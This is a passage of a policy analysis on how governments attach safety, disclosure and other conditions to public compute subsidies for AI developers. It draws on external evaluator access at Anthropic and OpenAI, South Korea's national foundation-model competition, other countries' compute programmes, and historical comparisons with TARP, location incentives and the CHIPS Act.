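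In Gan's model, falling a month behind both rivals costs the illustrative developer about $455 million by lowering its odds of winning. Disclosure that moved both rivals forward by a month should cost it about as much. A developer's secrets may also be gaining value. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, so a month's lead may now equal about two months of progress at the earlier pace.

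The burden of disclosure on a developer depends heavily on who receives the information. Anthropic gave METR information that it would not give to Parliament, presumably because METR had agreed to redactions and a parliamentary committee might publish what it learned. A government could use the same arrangement in a compute contract, with an independent evaluator reading everything and reporting its conclusions while the developer's methods stay private. The state would have to trust the evaluator's judgment, but it might get most of the safety benefit with a small fraction of the burden on the developer.

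Open release varies most in cost, from nothing for a start-up without customers to a large part of revenue for a company that sells access to its models. If OpenAI had lost half of its $13 billion revenue in 2025, that $6.5 billion would have equalled about a third of its research and development spending that year. It would have saved something by serving fewer customers, but would also have lost sales in later years. No compute grant now on offer is close to that size.

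### Requirements applied through cloud providers

A state can also change what happens to a developer that refuses its offer of public compute. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies supplying large amounts of compute should help governments enforce AI rules, much as banks check customers' identities to prevent money laundering. The suppliers would keep records of heavy users, verify what they were doing and deny service to those that broke the rules.

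If every supplier applied the state's safety conditions, a developer could no longer avoid them by buying privately. The illustrative start-up's $2 million compliance cost would then appear on both sides of its comparison. Its threshold would fall from 15% to 10% if public compute replaced its private deal, and to zero if the grant were added to that deal. The same would be true of the frontier developer's $500 million delay. With such a rule in place, the state would no longer need a subsidy to get the tests done, though it might still offer one for other reasons, such as keeping a company in the country.

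Suppliers can already see how much compute a customer uses, and Heim and colleagues think suppliers could probably tell whether the customer is training a frontier model. Suppliers can't confirm that the customer ran a particular safety test without access to its code and data. They could instead ask for an auditor's certificate, which would work better once reliable audits exist.

The proposal mainly covers customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. A start-up with a British grant worth $3 million would be outside it and could still buy compute without conditions. Heim and colleagues would apply the rules even to compute that a company supplies to itself, as Google and Meta do. A harder problem is that developers could move their work to countries with looser rules, and Heim and colleagues say that the scheme depends on many countries adopting it together.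 They based their American case on an executive order that would have made cloud companies identify foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Without such a rule, a cloud company that imposed safety conditions alone would probably lose business to its competitors.

### Assessors that developers accepted without a subsidy

Two frontier developers took on outside assessors in autumn 2026 without receiving any public compute, although the estimates so far treat conditions as a burden. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company supplied equipment and workspace. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.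 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all given METR access to their most capable internal models earlier in the year, according to METR's *Progress Report March - June 2026*.

The developers paid little for this. METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no money, and it relies on donations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out similar terms, with OpenAI covering compute, devices and desks but not salaries. Donors are in effect paying for much of the audit. If evaluators' budgets are what limits testing, a government might get more testing by funding evaluators than by giving compute to companies that already let evaluators in. In its *Progress Report September-November 2025*, METR said that each of its main areas of work, including assessing risk across the industry, could use about $5 million in 2026. That is less than the $6.25 million of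 compute that the illustrative frontier developer needed to accept paperwork conditions alone.

Developers may also expect to gain from being assessed. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists benefits including finding faults before they cause costly incidents, winning over cautious business customers and governments, and having evidence of reasonable care if someone sues. Insurers may also offer better terms. Anthropic's stated reason was that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to its safety work. It was also preparing to sell shares that autumn, and an outside assessment might reassure investors, though the company did not cite this as a motive.

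Political pressure probably played a part. Both companies had already promised outside assessment in the White House Accord, and Illinois will soon make audits compulsory. Skadden suggests that developers run a trial audit before the law requires one, so an early assessment can save trouble later. According to AnIntent, OpenAI publicly praised the Illinois law and Anthropic supported it, which they would be unlikely to do if they were determined to avoid audits.

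When a developer accepts assessors without being paid to, its benefits from the assessment are at least as large as its costs. The compliance cost in the threshold formula is then zero or negative, and a state that pays for the same assessment gets nothing new. But this holds only for the terms that the developers accepted, which left them a good deal of control.

OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant any extra access they request. It can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo and Transluce can still say publicly how the restrictions affected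 their conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings.

Mowshowitz argues that these agreements fall short of the pledge Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. A company can scale back a voluntary commitment in this way because nobody outside it can insist on the original promise. A compute contract could set the level of access in advance and guarantee assessors the right to study internal models and publish what they find. A state would have to offer a frontier developer enough compute to accept those terms. Anthropic's refusal to show its redacted evidence to Parliament suggests that developers would want a lot of compute in return for full publication, but they might accept guaranteed access with confidential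 reporting for much less.

A government can learn what its conditions cost developers by asking them to bid. Suppose four start-ups would accept a set of audit and disclosure terms in return for compute worth $1 million, $2 million, $4 million and $7 million, and the state has two places. It takes the two lowest bids and gives each winner compute worth $4 million, the lowest losing bid. A start-up that needs $2 million gains nothing by asking for $3 million, because its bid doesn't set its own payment, and it would lose its place if it asked for more than $4 million. The state pays $8 million for terms that the winners would have accepted for $3 million, and the extra $5 million is what it pays to get honest bids. The method doesn't work for frontier developers if the state wants all of them to take part, because then no losing bid sets the payment.

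## Public compute programmes: who accepted, who declined and on what terms

Governments have so far set the terms of their compute offers and invited applications instead of asking developers to bid. Outsiders can therefore judge what developers will accept only by who applies, drops out or refuses. South Korea has the fullest record because three well-known companies publicly declined to enter a national competition.

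### South Korea's competition for a national model

In June 2025 South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT invited teams to build a home-grown foundation model, a general-purpose model that companies can adapt to many uses. It wanted the model to reach at least 95% of the performance of the leading models released worldwide in the previous six months. The ministry would choose up to five teams and narrow them to two through staged evaluations. According to AI Matters, each team would start with 500 GPUs and could get more than 1,000 if it did well. A joint plan by several ministries, 관계부처 합동's *'국가 AI역량 강화방안' 후속조치* (2025), had already budgeted 157.6 billion won (about $117 million at the October 2026 rate of roughly 1,350 won to the dollar) to rent 2,000 GPUs for the project.

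Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, put the total budget of Korea's national AI foundation model competition at about $350 million. Fifteen consortia applied, and ten passed a document check. In August 2025 the ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. Naver runs the country's main search engine, NC AI belongs to a games company, and Upstage is a start-up. The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025) named two large companies among the losers: Kakao, which runs the main messaging app, and the telecoms company KT.

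Each team had to develop its model independently and release it openly. The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies* reported that the ministry gave high marks for both when it chose the teams. In return, Upstage, NC AI and LG AI Research could each borrow 1,024 H100s or 512 of the newer B200s. Six months of 1,024 H100s would have cost about $8.7 million at that spring's contract prices. All five teams shared data that the state bought for them, and each received another 2.8 billion won ($2.1 million) to build its own datasets, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Budget Invested in GPUs, Data, and Labor Costs*.

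SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, two of the five teams, borrowed no GPUs in 2025, because they had won a separate tender to rent chips to the government for the project. They still accepted the conditions, and received data and the status of a national team. Both had been training their own language models since before ChatGPT came out, so promising to build independently probably required little beyond what they already planned.

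### Why the ministry removed Naver Cloud and NC AI

The teams presented their first models in December 2025, and the ministry scored them out of 100. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, a panel of ten outside experts for 35 and trials by 49 experienced users for 25. On 15 January 2026 the ministry announced that LG AI Research had come first with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7. NC AI came last and was eliminated. The ministry had planned to remove only one team, but it also disqualified Naver Cloud for breaking the independence rule.

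The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* reports officials' explanation of the rule. A team could use open-source tools, but it had to train its model from scratch, with its own data and training process, and no outside licence could restrict what South Korea did with the result. Naver had trained its main language model itself, but for images and sound it used encoders (components that turn pictures or audio into a form a language model can process) from the Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba. The licence on those encoders was not a problem. The ministry objected because Naver had kept Alibaba's trained weights when the rule required it to start from new ones.

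Kan and colleagues are more sympathetic to Naver. They say that the rules on borrowing open-source parts were unclear until the teams had submitted their models, and that Naver maintained it had its own encoders and could swap them in at any time. If so, meeting the rule would have cost Naver very little, and the company was hurt by misjudging how the ministry would interpret it. A developer that accepts a vague condition has to allow for this risk. If it sees a 20% chance that officials will later demand $10 million of extra work, that adds $2 million to its expected compliance cost.

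### Why three companies stayed out

With only three teams left instead of four, the ministry opened one more place to any company, including those it had just removed. Naver Cloud, NC AI and Kakao said within days that they would not apply, while KT was still discussing whether to. Naver planned to continue with its own model, HyperCLOVA X, and NC AI said it would focus on AI for particular industries and for machines such as robots.

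Unnamed people in the industry gave blunter reasons. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver, Kakao, and NC All Decline Second Attempt* (2026) reported doubts that a newcomer could build a model from scratch in the time available, and a fear of being labelled a company that had failed twice. Insiders said in The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026) that the competition would take staff and machines away from companies' own products, and that newcomers would face rivals who had started the previous year. Critics also complained that the judging criteria had changed between rounds and that nobody knew how useful the winning models would be.

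These people were not speaking for the three companies, so their accounts are only a guide to what the boards were thinking. But none of the reported reasons is about the price of compute. Naver joined in 2025 without any free GPUs, and in 2026 it turned down an offer that would probably have included them, since its exclusion from receiving them as a supplier covered only the first year. A larger grant might have changed its mind, but it does not seem to have been short of compute.

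The threshold calculation can include the risk of failing in public. Suppose the offer is $30 million of GPU time. A large company could rent the same chips at a 22% discount, so the offer saves it $23.4 million, and competing takes staff time worth $10 million to it. If the ministry drops one team in four at the next evaluation, the company has a 25% chance of losing. It should stay out if losing would cost it more than about $54 million, equivalent to a fall of about 0.5% in the share price of a company worth $10 billion.

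A little-known start-up has much less reputation to lose, and may gain from the publicity even if it is eliminated. The reputational part of the compliance cost therefore grows with the size of the developer, as delay and lost secrets do, although this condition has nothing to do with safety. A safety test with public results would have the same effect. The ministry could have kept failures quieter, but the public would then have learned less about what its money bought. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, conceded in October 2026 that the competition had created a stigma for the companies it eliminated.

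Kakao also kept its access to public money after refusing. In August 2026 the ministry chose three consortia, led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT, to offer AI chatbots and agents to the whole population using Korean models. The ministry's 2027 budget proposal set aside 250 billion won ($185 million) for the scheme, including rent for around 2,000 B200s, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. A state that runs several programmes weakens the conditions on each if a company that refuses one can get much the same support from another.

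### Motif's entry and removal

The Financial News also quoted people who thought smaller companies would take the extra place for the GPUs alone, because state-backed access to good chips was so rare in South Korea. The ministry did give the place to a small company, Motif Technologies, which had fewer than 30 staff, had raised $17 million and had failed to make the first five in 2025.

Kan and colleagues report that Motif's model, Motif 3, scored ten points above Upstage's on a widely used index of model ability, and also beat the best American open models. They estimate the compute cost of Motif 3 at about $15 million, including experiments. Six months of GPU support at the level the ministry now gives each remaining team would cover that cost twice. For a developer this size, a public programme can cover all research compute, so the usual distinction between the final training run and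 the work before it no longer matters.

On 18 August 2026 the ministry removed Motif as well. Officials said it had shown world-class technology but rated lower for usability. The gap between the first and last teams was 4 points on benchmarks, 2.4 in the expert scores and 5 in the user scores, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*. Kan and colleagues say Motif came first on benchmarks and last on the other two measures. If so, it led any other team by at most 4 points on benchmarks and trailed by up to 7.4 points on the other two combined.

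They also heard that the expert reviewers feared foreign investors might take Motif's technology abroad. They found this fear puzzling because every team had to publish its technology anyway. They think Motif may now have to leave South Korea to find money and chips. The ministry offered Motif no special help beyond the right to apply to other schemes. One of these lends GPUs to companies, universities and research institutes, and its guide for applicants, *「첨단 GPU 활용 지원 사업」 사용자 수시 모집 공모 안내서* (2026), has a section on what users must pay towards the cost.

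A place in such a competition is worth less than its headline value because a team can lose its support at each stage. When Motif joined, the plan was to cut four teams to three and then two, and to support the last two throughout 2027. If each half-year of GPUs is worth $30 million, a team that lasts to the end receives $120 million. A team with an average chance at each stage is certain of the first $30 million, has a 75% chance of the next $30 million and a 50% chance of the last $60 million. Its expected support is $82.5 million, about two-thirds of the full amount. If the company could get a private contract for the same chips, that contract would at least not carry the risk of elimination.

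### How large the Korean support is

For the third stage, which began in September 2026, the ministry lends each remaining team about 1,000 GPUs. Officials valued this at 40 billion won ($30 million) per team for six months, or 120 billion won for all three, based on the cost of renting the chips. That is about $6.80 per GPU-hour. The official figures don't name the chip, but the price lies between the April and November 2026 price readings for the B200.

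This is tiny by the standard of American frontier developers. Anthropic was spending that much on research compute every 13 hours in the first half of 2026. It is much larger relative to the spending of Chinese challengers. A year of the Korean support would be worth about $59 million, or 42% of what MiniMax spent on research compute in the year to September 2025 and 27% of what Z.ai spent in the year to June. Rents have risen since then, so the Korean money buys less than these percentages imply. Still, a company of that size would have to think hard before refusing the offer over an audit that cost a million dollars.

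Kan and colleagues take Motif's results as evidence that a good model costs less than most people think. Ryu was more pessimistic about frontier models, saying in 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]* that support on the scale of 1,000 GPUs per company was not enough to keep up with them and that investment had to move to a completely different level.

### The frontier programme planned for 2027

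The government has responded with a second programme alongside the competition. Nam reports that it planned to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion), with 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion won for training data. Participating companies must raise matching private money, and the state will receive shares. On 2 December 2026 the National Assembly passed a 2027 budget with 4.6 trillion won for GPUs, data and skilled staff, according to *내년 과기정통부 예산 29.7조원...AI･첨단과학기술 본격 투자* (연, 2026).

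Private investors may contribute more than the state. At a parliamentary hearing in October, the lawmaker Park Jeong-ha put the total at 16 trillion won, with about 5 trillion coming from the state and 11 trillion ($8.1 billion) from private investors. The state's share would then be 31%, compared with 50% if private investors only matched its contribution.

Both percentages overstate what a company gains, because the state receives shares in return. Suppose a company receives GPUs and data worth 4.7 trillion won and gives the state shares worth 4 trillion. The subsidy is the remaining 0.7 trillion won, about 4% of a 16 trillion won project. If the company could sell the same shares to another investor for 4 trillion won, it gains only that 4% from the state's offer and must weigh it against the state's conditions. The offer is worth more to a company that can't find other investors, but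 such a company will struggle to raise 11 trillion won of matching money. The matching rule therefore favours companies with good private alternatives, unless private investors invest only because the state has.

Park worried that a company with this much capital would amount to a monopoly favour for a few, and that the government would lean on businesses to invest, in which case their participation would be little evidence of whether the terms were attractive. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, replied that fear of favouritism had already changed the design. The first idea was to give the frontier work to the competition's two winners. Each would have received more than 10,000 GPUs instead of 1,000, so the ministry chose an open call and switched from grants to shares, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*. The bargaining formulas leave out this limit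 on coverage, since the share needed to win over a big company may be more than a parliament will let a government give to one company.

The ministry meant to open the call as soon as the budget passed and choose recipients around February 2027, the same month it picks the competition's final two. 이 (2026), in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*, quotes one of the competition's expert judges, who said that starting the new programme before the old one finished was bound to confuse the companies. In October the ministry had not decided how to invest, whether to set up a special company for the purpose, or whether to admit foreign investors. 유 (2026), in *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에*, complained that companies still could not tell what they would gain by joining.

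Some companies had told the ministry that they preferred this approach. Nam reports that when the ministry asked the teams in the competition, they said reaching the frontier would take a single concentrated effort. Others doubt that the two programmes can coexist. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University argued in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) that once a frontier model exists, Korean companies and public bodies will use it. The winners of the competition would then have met its conditions for a smaller market than they expected.

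Even this programme is small compared with what the leading AI companies spend. At the rate Anthropic spent on research compute in the first half of 2026, the state's $3.48 billion would last about 65 days and the full 16 trillion won about seven months. Ryu called parity with the richest American companies an unrealistic goal, but thought a model close to the best Chinese ones was achievable.

### Terms in other countries

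There is almost no record of refusals in other governments' programmes. The table compares the two South Korean programmes with those in Canada, India, China, the EU and the United Kingdom.

| Programme | Share of compute cost covered | Main conditions | Recipients | Known refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, model competition | Free loan of GPUs, about 1,000 per team in late 2026 | Model built from scratch, open release, evaluation at each stage | LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage remain | Naver Cloud, NC AI and Kakao, for the extra place |
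| South Korea, frontier programme | About 30–50% of the project, in return for shares | Matching private money | To be chosen around February 2027 | None known |
| Canada, AI Compute Access Fund | Two-thirds for Canadian cloud services, half for foreign ones until March 2027 | Location of the compute sets the rate | Small firms | None known |
| India, IndiaAI Mission | 40% for Sarvam AI | Shares of perhaps 1–2%, with a later pledge to release models | Sarvam AI | None known |
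| Chinese cities, compute vouchers | 40–50% | Vary by city | AI firms | None known |
| EU, frontier model competition | Free, up to 2.5% of EuroHPC capacity for a year | EU control, model of at least 400 billion parameters, open weights | Consortium led by Domyn | None known |
| United Kingdom, Sovereign AI | Free, up to 1 million GPU-hours | AI research in the UK, due diligence | Start-ups chosen from over 200 applicants | None known |

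Programmes that cover a larger share of compute costs do not consistently impose heavier conditions. The UK offers free hours on light terms, the EU offers them on heavy terms, and India takes equity in return for covering 40% of the cost. Terms would probably be more consistent if states based them on what developers would accept. Instead, states seem to choose conditions that suit their industrial plans and then see who applies.

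Canada's fund is the easiest to judge with the threshold formulas, because it pays part of whatever the firm's supplier charges. A firm can negotiate its own discount and still have two-thirds of the discounted bill paid. For example, a firm with $3 million of compute at list price and a 22% discount would pay $2.34 million privately. The state would cover $1.56 million of that, so accepting makes sense as long as the conditions cost the firm less than $1.56 million. With vouchers that apply only to list prices, the firm would lose its discount, and the threshold would fall to $1.34 million.

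The location condition gets stronger in April 2027, when Canada stops subsidising foreign cloud services. A Canadian supplier can then charge up to three times the foreign price and still cost the firm less, up from one and a half times now. Canadian cloud companies may therefore keep some of the subsidy by raising their prices, in which case the official rate of two-thirds would overstate what developers get.

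The EU plans to build AI gigafactories, very large computing centres funded partly with public money. The subsidy goes to whoever builds the centre and reaches developers only through the price of access, so the share of a developer's compute costs that it covers is unknown until the operators publish their prices. Japan's industry ministry subsidises compute more directly through GENIAC, a programme that supports companies and research groups training foundation models. In the United States, AI companies have provided some support to the government's Genesis Mission.

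A company that reads the terms and decides against applying normally tells nobody, so the empty column of refusals doesn't show that developers nearly always accept. The South Korean refusals became public because the companies were already famous contestants or applicants and reporters were asking about the extra place. Nobody has published a list of the Korean developers that never applied in 2025, or of the British start-ups that decided against applying for a million free GPU-hours because of the paperwork.

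Developers with high compliance costs tend to decline, so surveys of recipients understate what the conditions cost developers as a whole. Suppose 100 developers face compliance costs spread evenly from zero to $10 million, and a state offers each a $3 million grant. About 30 will accept. A survey of those recipients will find an average cost of $1.5 million and none above $3 million, though the average for all 100 developers is $5 million. The state would have to double the grant to bring in 60 developers, but it could not learn this from the survey, which leaves out everyone who declined.

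It is also hard to tell which benefits led developers to accept. The Korean teams received GPUs, data, help with hiring and national publicity in one package. SK Telecom joined in 2025 for the package without the GPUs, so its acceptance can't be used to calculate a price per GPU-hour.

### How many programmes ask for safety or disclosure

The main terms of the seven programmes in the table include no safety tests beyond the legal minimum, though the detailed contracts may contain some. The most prominent conditions are national control or location, open release, shares or private investment.

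South Korea's competition at least measured safety. In the first round, the National Information Society Agency, a public body, ran tests covering safety, mathematics, reasoning, understanding of long texts and reliability. The tests were worth 10 points out of 100 in total. If the topics counted equally, safety was worth 2 points, while LG AI Research finished more than 10 points above the average. The agency's tests were worth 15 points in the second round, which would raise safety to 3 if the topics stayed the same. A team that ignored safety would have lost few points, and Naver's use of borrowed encoders hurt it more than a zero on safety could have.

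Disclosure is a little more common, mostly in the form of open release. The EU and South Korea require open release, and Sarvam has promised it. Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders test it, but doesn't reveal what the developer found in its own tests or what went wrong during training.

The Korean ministry went further in private. Its ten experts read each team's technical reports and training logs to check that the work was original. LG AI Research and SK Telecom, both parts of very large business groups, allowed this. This is close to the confidential access that safety assessors want, and a state could ask a similar panel to read a developer's safety tests and incident records. Companies behind the frontier have fewer secrets to protect than Anthropic does, so their consent is weak evidence of what a leading developer would accept.

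The frontier programme is South Korea's best chance to try safety conditions, because the state can pay for them by taking fewer shares. If an outside audit and a short delay before release would cost the chosen company 100 billion won ($74 million), the ministry could reduce its stake by that amount, about 2% of its investment.

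## How firms and governments responded to other subsidies with conditions

Public compute programmes are new, and companies that decline them usually don't say so publicly. Older subsidies are better documented. Researchers have studied how American banks, manufacturers and state governments decided whether to take public money, and in many cases could also see what alternatives each recipient had.

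### Banks that refused or returned rescue money

In October 2008, during the financial crisis, the US Treasury began buying shares in banks under the Capital Purchase Program, the first part of the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). *Exiting TARP* (2011), an audit by TARP's official watchdog, SIGTARP, reports that Treasury had invested $204.9 billion in 707 institutions by the end of 2009. Each bank could receive an investment worth 1–3% of its risk-weighted assets (its loans and investments, with riskier ones counting for more), up to $25 billion. In return, Treasury got preferred shares with a 5% dividend, plus the right to buy more shares later at a fixed price. Lawson and Kulam's *US Capital Purchase Program* reports that all eligible banks could join on the same terms, which limited dividends, share buybacks and executive pay.

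The U.S. Treasury's original limits on pay were mild. They barred large severance payments to senior executives and made banks recover bonuses based on figures later proved wrong. Congress tightened the limits in a February 2009 Act. The new limits covered banks that already had the money as well as later applicants, according to a law firm's briefing, Cleary Gottlieb's *Overview of the Executive Compensation Provisions* (2009). Even then, the rules did not directly cap base salaries (SIGTARP, 2009). The same Act ended a rule that had generally stopped banks from repaying within three years, so a bank that disliked the new conditions could ask to leave.

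Brian Cadman, Mary Ellen Carter and Luann Lynch found that 35 of 263 listed banks approved for TARP money, or 13%, turned it down. Banks with higher chief executive pay were more likely to refuse. Hayward (2012), in a summary for Carter's university, reports that the banks that declined went on to lend as much as those that accepted and had equally strong capital. The pay limits may therefore have saved public money by putting off banks that didn't need it. Bayazitova and Shivdasani (2012), in *Assessing TARP*, also found that strong banks stayed out and that concerns about pay led banks to reject the money or leave the programme.

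Uniform terms help explain why stronger banks refused public money. In a hypothetical example, two banks are each offered $1 billion at 5%, with pay limits that would cost each of them $20 million a year. Private investors would charge the weaker bank 10% and the stronger one 6%. The public money would save the weaker bank $50 million a year, so it accepts. It would save the stronger bank only $10 million, so that bank refuses, even though the conditions cost both banks the same. Flanagan and Purnanandam found that riskier banks did receive a larger subsidy, because the terms varied little with risk.

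Fifty-two listed banks left TARP in 2009, roughly a fifth of those that had joined. Wilson and Wu (2012), in *Escaping TARP*, found that banks that raised private capital that year were significantly more likely to repay and leave. Banks that left early also tended to be larger, with stronger capital and fewer bad loans, and to have paid their chief executives more in 2008.

It is hard to tell how much the pay limits drove these exits. The Act that tightened the conditions also let banks leave, so some may have left because they now could. Regulators' rules also partly explain why, among the largest banks, those with private alternatives left first. The largest banks could repay only after passing a stress test and showing that they could sell new shares. Nine repaid in June 2009, while regulators made eight weaker ones wait.

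The evidence on executive pay is weaker than the evidence on capital. An earlier abstract of Wilson and Wu's paper, listed in *Research on Bank Bailouts and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, reported that the effect of pay disappeared after controlling for other differences between banks, but the published version reported a significant effect. *TARP from the Banks' Perspective* used transcripts of earnings calls from 120 larger listed banks, of which 14 did not apply and seven declined after approval. None of the study's measures of chief executive pay predicted which banks declined, but strong capital did. With only seven refusals, though, the study could easily have missed a real effect of pay.

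The calls also showed that an unchanged offer can quickly lose its appeal. In the first round, in autumn 2008, more than 40% of the banks described the money as cheap. In the next round only about 5% did, because interest rates had fallen sharply while Treasury's dividend stayed at 5%. Banks that thought the price favourable were 13 percentage points more likely to apply. A compute offer with fixed terms could lose its appeal in the same way if rental prices fall before developers have to decide.

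Once the strong banks had left, the others became more eager to follow. SIGTARP reports that large banks worried about the stigma of staying and about how investors would see the last bank to leave. In November 2009 regulators told the remaining banks that they could repay quickly if they raised at least $1 of new common equity for every $2 they returned. Bank of America, Citigroup and Wells Fargo all repaid in December, though only Citigroup had met that minimum. A compute programme could lose participants in a similar way. If leading developers refuse its safety tests, customers may take acceptance as a sign that a company needed the compute too badly to refuse.

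The threat of government-appointed directors had a clearer effect on banks than the pay rules did. If a bank missed six dividend payments, Treasury could appoint directors to its board. *The Carrot and the Stick* (Mücke, Pelizzon, Pezone and colleagues, 2024) found that many banks missed up to five payments but far fewer missed a sixth. Banks short of cash evidently found the money to avoid a government director. Performance improved and chief executive pay fell at the banks where Treasury appointed directors, though banks that miss six dividends are unusual, and some might have recovered anyway.

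Pay limits affect the people who decide whether to accept, so a bank's managers might refuse money that would have helped its shareholders. A safety audit costs the company money but barely affects its executives' income. AI companies may therefore be slower to refuse than the banks were, unless a condition exposes executives' decisions or gives the state a seat on the board. Governments also had far more power over banks. Nine of the largest agreed to take $125 billion at a single meeting with the Treasury secretary in October 2008, and *TARP from the Banks' Perspective* classifies six of the banks in its sample as forced participants. No government has comparable power over Anthropic or OpenAI, whose finances do not depend on a central bank or a deposit insurer.

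### Incentives for choosing a location

The economist Timothy Bartik estimated in Route Fifty's *How Cities and States Can Stop the Incentive Madness* (2019) that American states and cities give companies about $50 billion a year in incentives to open, expand or keep sites. Companies have little reason to refuse a tax break for something they already plan to do, so researchers have mostly asked how often incentives change companies' decisions.

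Bartik (2018), in *'But For' Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, reviewed 34 estimates from 30 American studies and concluded that a typical incentive changes the decision of 2–25% of the firms that receive it. The rest would have done much the same without the money. Most of the estimates were probably too high. If a state gives incentives mainly to firms that already want to expand there, comparing them with other firms makes the incentive look responsible for growth that would have happened anyway. According to the Upjohn Institute's summary of the review, *How effective are local economic development incentives?*, the median estimate was 23.5% in the studies with this kind of bias, 3.4% in those with no obvious bias, and 12.7% across all the studies.

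If a state gives $3 million of compute to each developer and the grant changes 12.7% of their decisions, the state pays about $24 million for each decision it changes. At 3.4%, it pays about $88 million. But a conditional grant can change two decisions, whether a developer trains its model in the country and whether it has the model tested. A start-up that would have trained the same model anyway may still go through an audit it would otherwise have skipped. The state should count that audit as a gain even if the start-up would have bought the compute itself.

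Location incentives are small beside a firm's other costs, which helps to explain why they have so little effect on where firms locate. Bartik told Route Fifty that a typical package offsets about 30% of a firm's state and local business taxes, and that the cost and productivity of labour matter more. If those taxes equal 5% of the firm's output, the package is worth 1.5% of output. Amazon put its second headquarters in northern Virginia although neighbouring Maryland had offered much more. Much of Virginia's offer went to a new university campus, better public transport and training, which Amazon could not easily have bought.

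Larger subsidy packages change more decisions, but each changed decision costs more. Wisconsin offered the electronics manufacturer Foxconn about ten times as much per job as the average deal. Bartik's *Have We Reached Foxconn Level 5?* suggests that a package of that size might change more than three-quarters of decisions, compared with less than a quarter for an ordinary one. In his model, an ordinary package produces $1.20 of benefits for local residents per dollar spent, and a Foxconn-sized one produces 30 cents. The estimate for very large packages depends on the model's assumptions because there have been few such deals to observe.

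The form of a subsidy also affects its cost per job. Bartik (2021), in *Improving State Economic Development Policies*, estimates that each job created costs $200,000 with typical incentives and $140,000 with incentives paid up front, as managers appear to care little about tax relief ten years away. Customised training costs $40,000 per job, and advice for small manufacturers costs $30,000, because small firms often can't get good services on their own. A compute programme that also supplied engineers or data might gain more from start-ups than one that spent the same money on extra GPU-hours, though engineers are expensive and in short supply.

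AI developers are more likely than manufacturers to respond to a subsidy of a given percentage, because compute makes up so much of their spending. If a start-up spends 60% of its budget on compute, a 40% compute subsidy cuts its total costs by 24%, many times the effect of a typical location package. A frontier developer is more like the firms in Bartik's research, because it would almost certainly train its model without public help. A grant with no additional conditions would therefore change very little.

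### The CHIPS Act

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to support chip manufacturing in the United States. The Commerce Department negotiated each grant separately and generally aimed to cover 5–15% of a project's cost. Four of the largest agreements, finalised in late 2024, fell within that range.

| Company | Grant, up to | Planned investment | Grant as share of investment |
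|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | $7.9bn | About $90bn | 9% |
| TSMC | $6.6bn | $65bn | 10% |
| Samsung | $4.7bn | $37bn | 13% |
| Texas Instruments | $1.6bn | $18bn | 9% |

Companies that received more than $150 million had to share part of any profits above their projections and produce a childcare plan for their workers. They also had to agree not to substantially expand advanced chip production in China for ten years.

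Besides the grants, chipmakers could claim a tax credit worth 25% of their spending on factories and equipment, which Congress later raised to 35%. The credit carried the restriction on expansion in China but not the childcare or profit-sharing terms. A company could therefore refuse a grant and keep most of its public support. The grant, worth about a tenth of the investment, had to compensate only for the extra terms and the trouble of negotiating them.

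TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, objected to those terms before accepting them. In March 2023 its chairman, Mark Liu, called some of them unacceptable and said he hoped they would change. TSMC signed for a $6.6 billion subsidy in November 2024. Companies have a reason to complain during negotiations, and a government that had taken Liu's words at face value would have overestimated how burdensome the terms were for TSMC.

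The profit-sharing term was easier to accept because a company would never have to hand back more than 75% of its grant. TSMC could lose at most about $5 billion of its $6.6 billion, however well its factories did. A compute contract could also limit a developer's burden, for instance by promising that a safety review would delay release by at most six weeks. A developer is more likely to accept a known cost of $50 million than a condition that will probably cost $20 million but might cost $500 million.

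In January 2024, the US Commerce Department offered Microchip Technology $162 million to expand factories in Colorado and Oregon. By December, demand for the company's chips had fallen, and it was closing a factory in Arizona. It paused its application because it no longer needed the extra capacity. Similarly, a developer with idle chips has little use for public compute.

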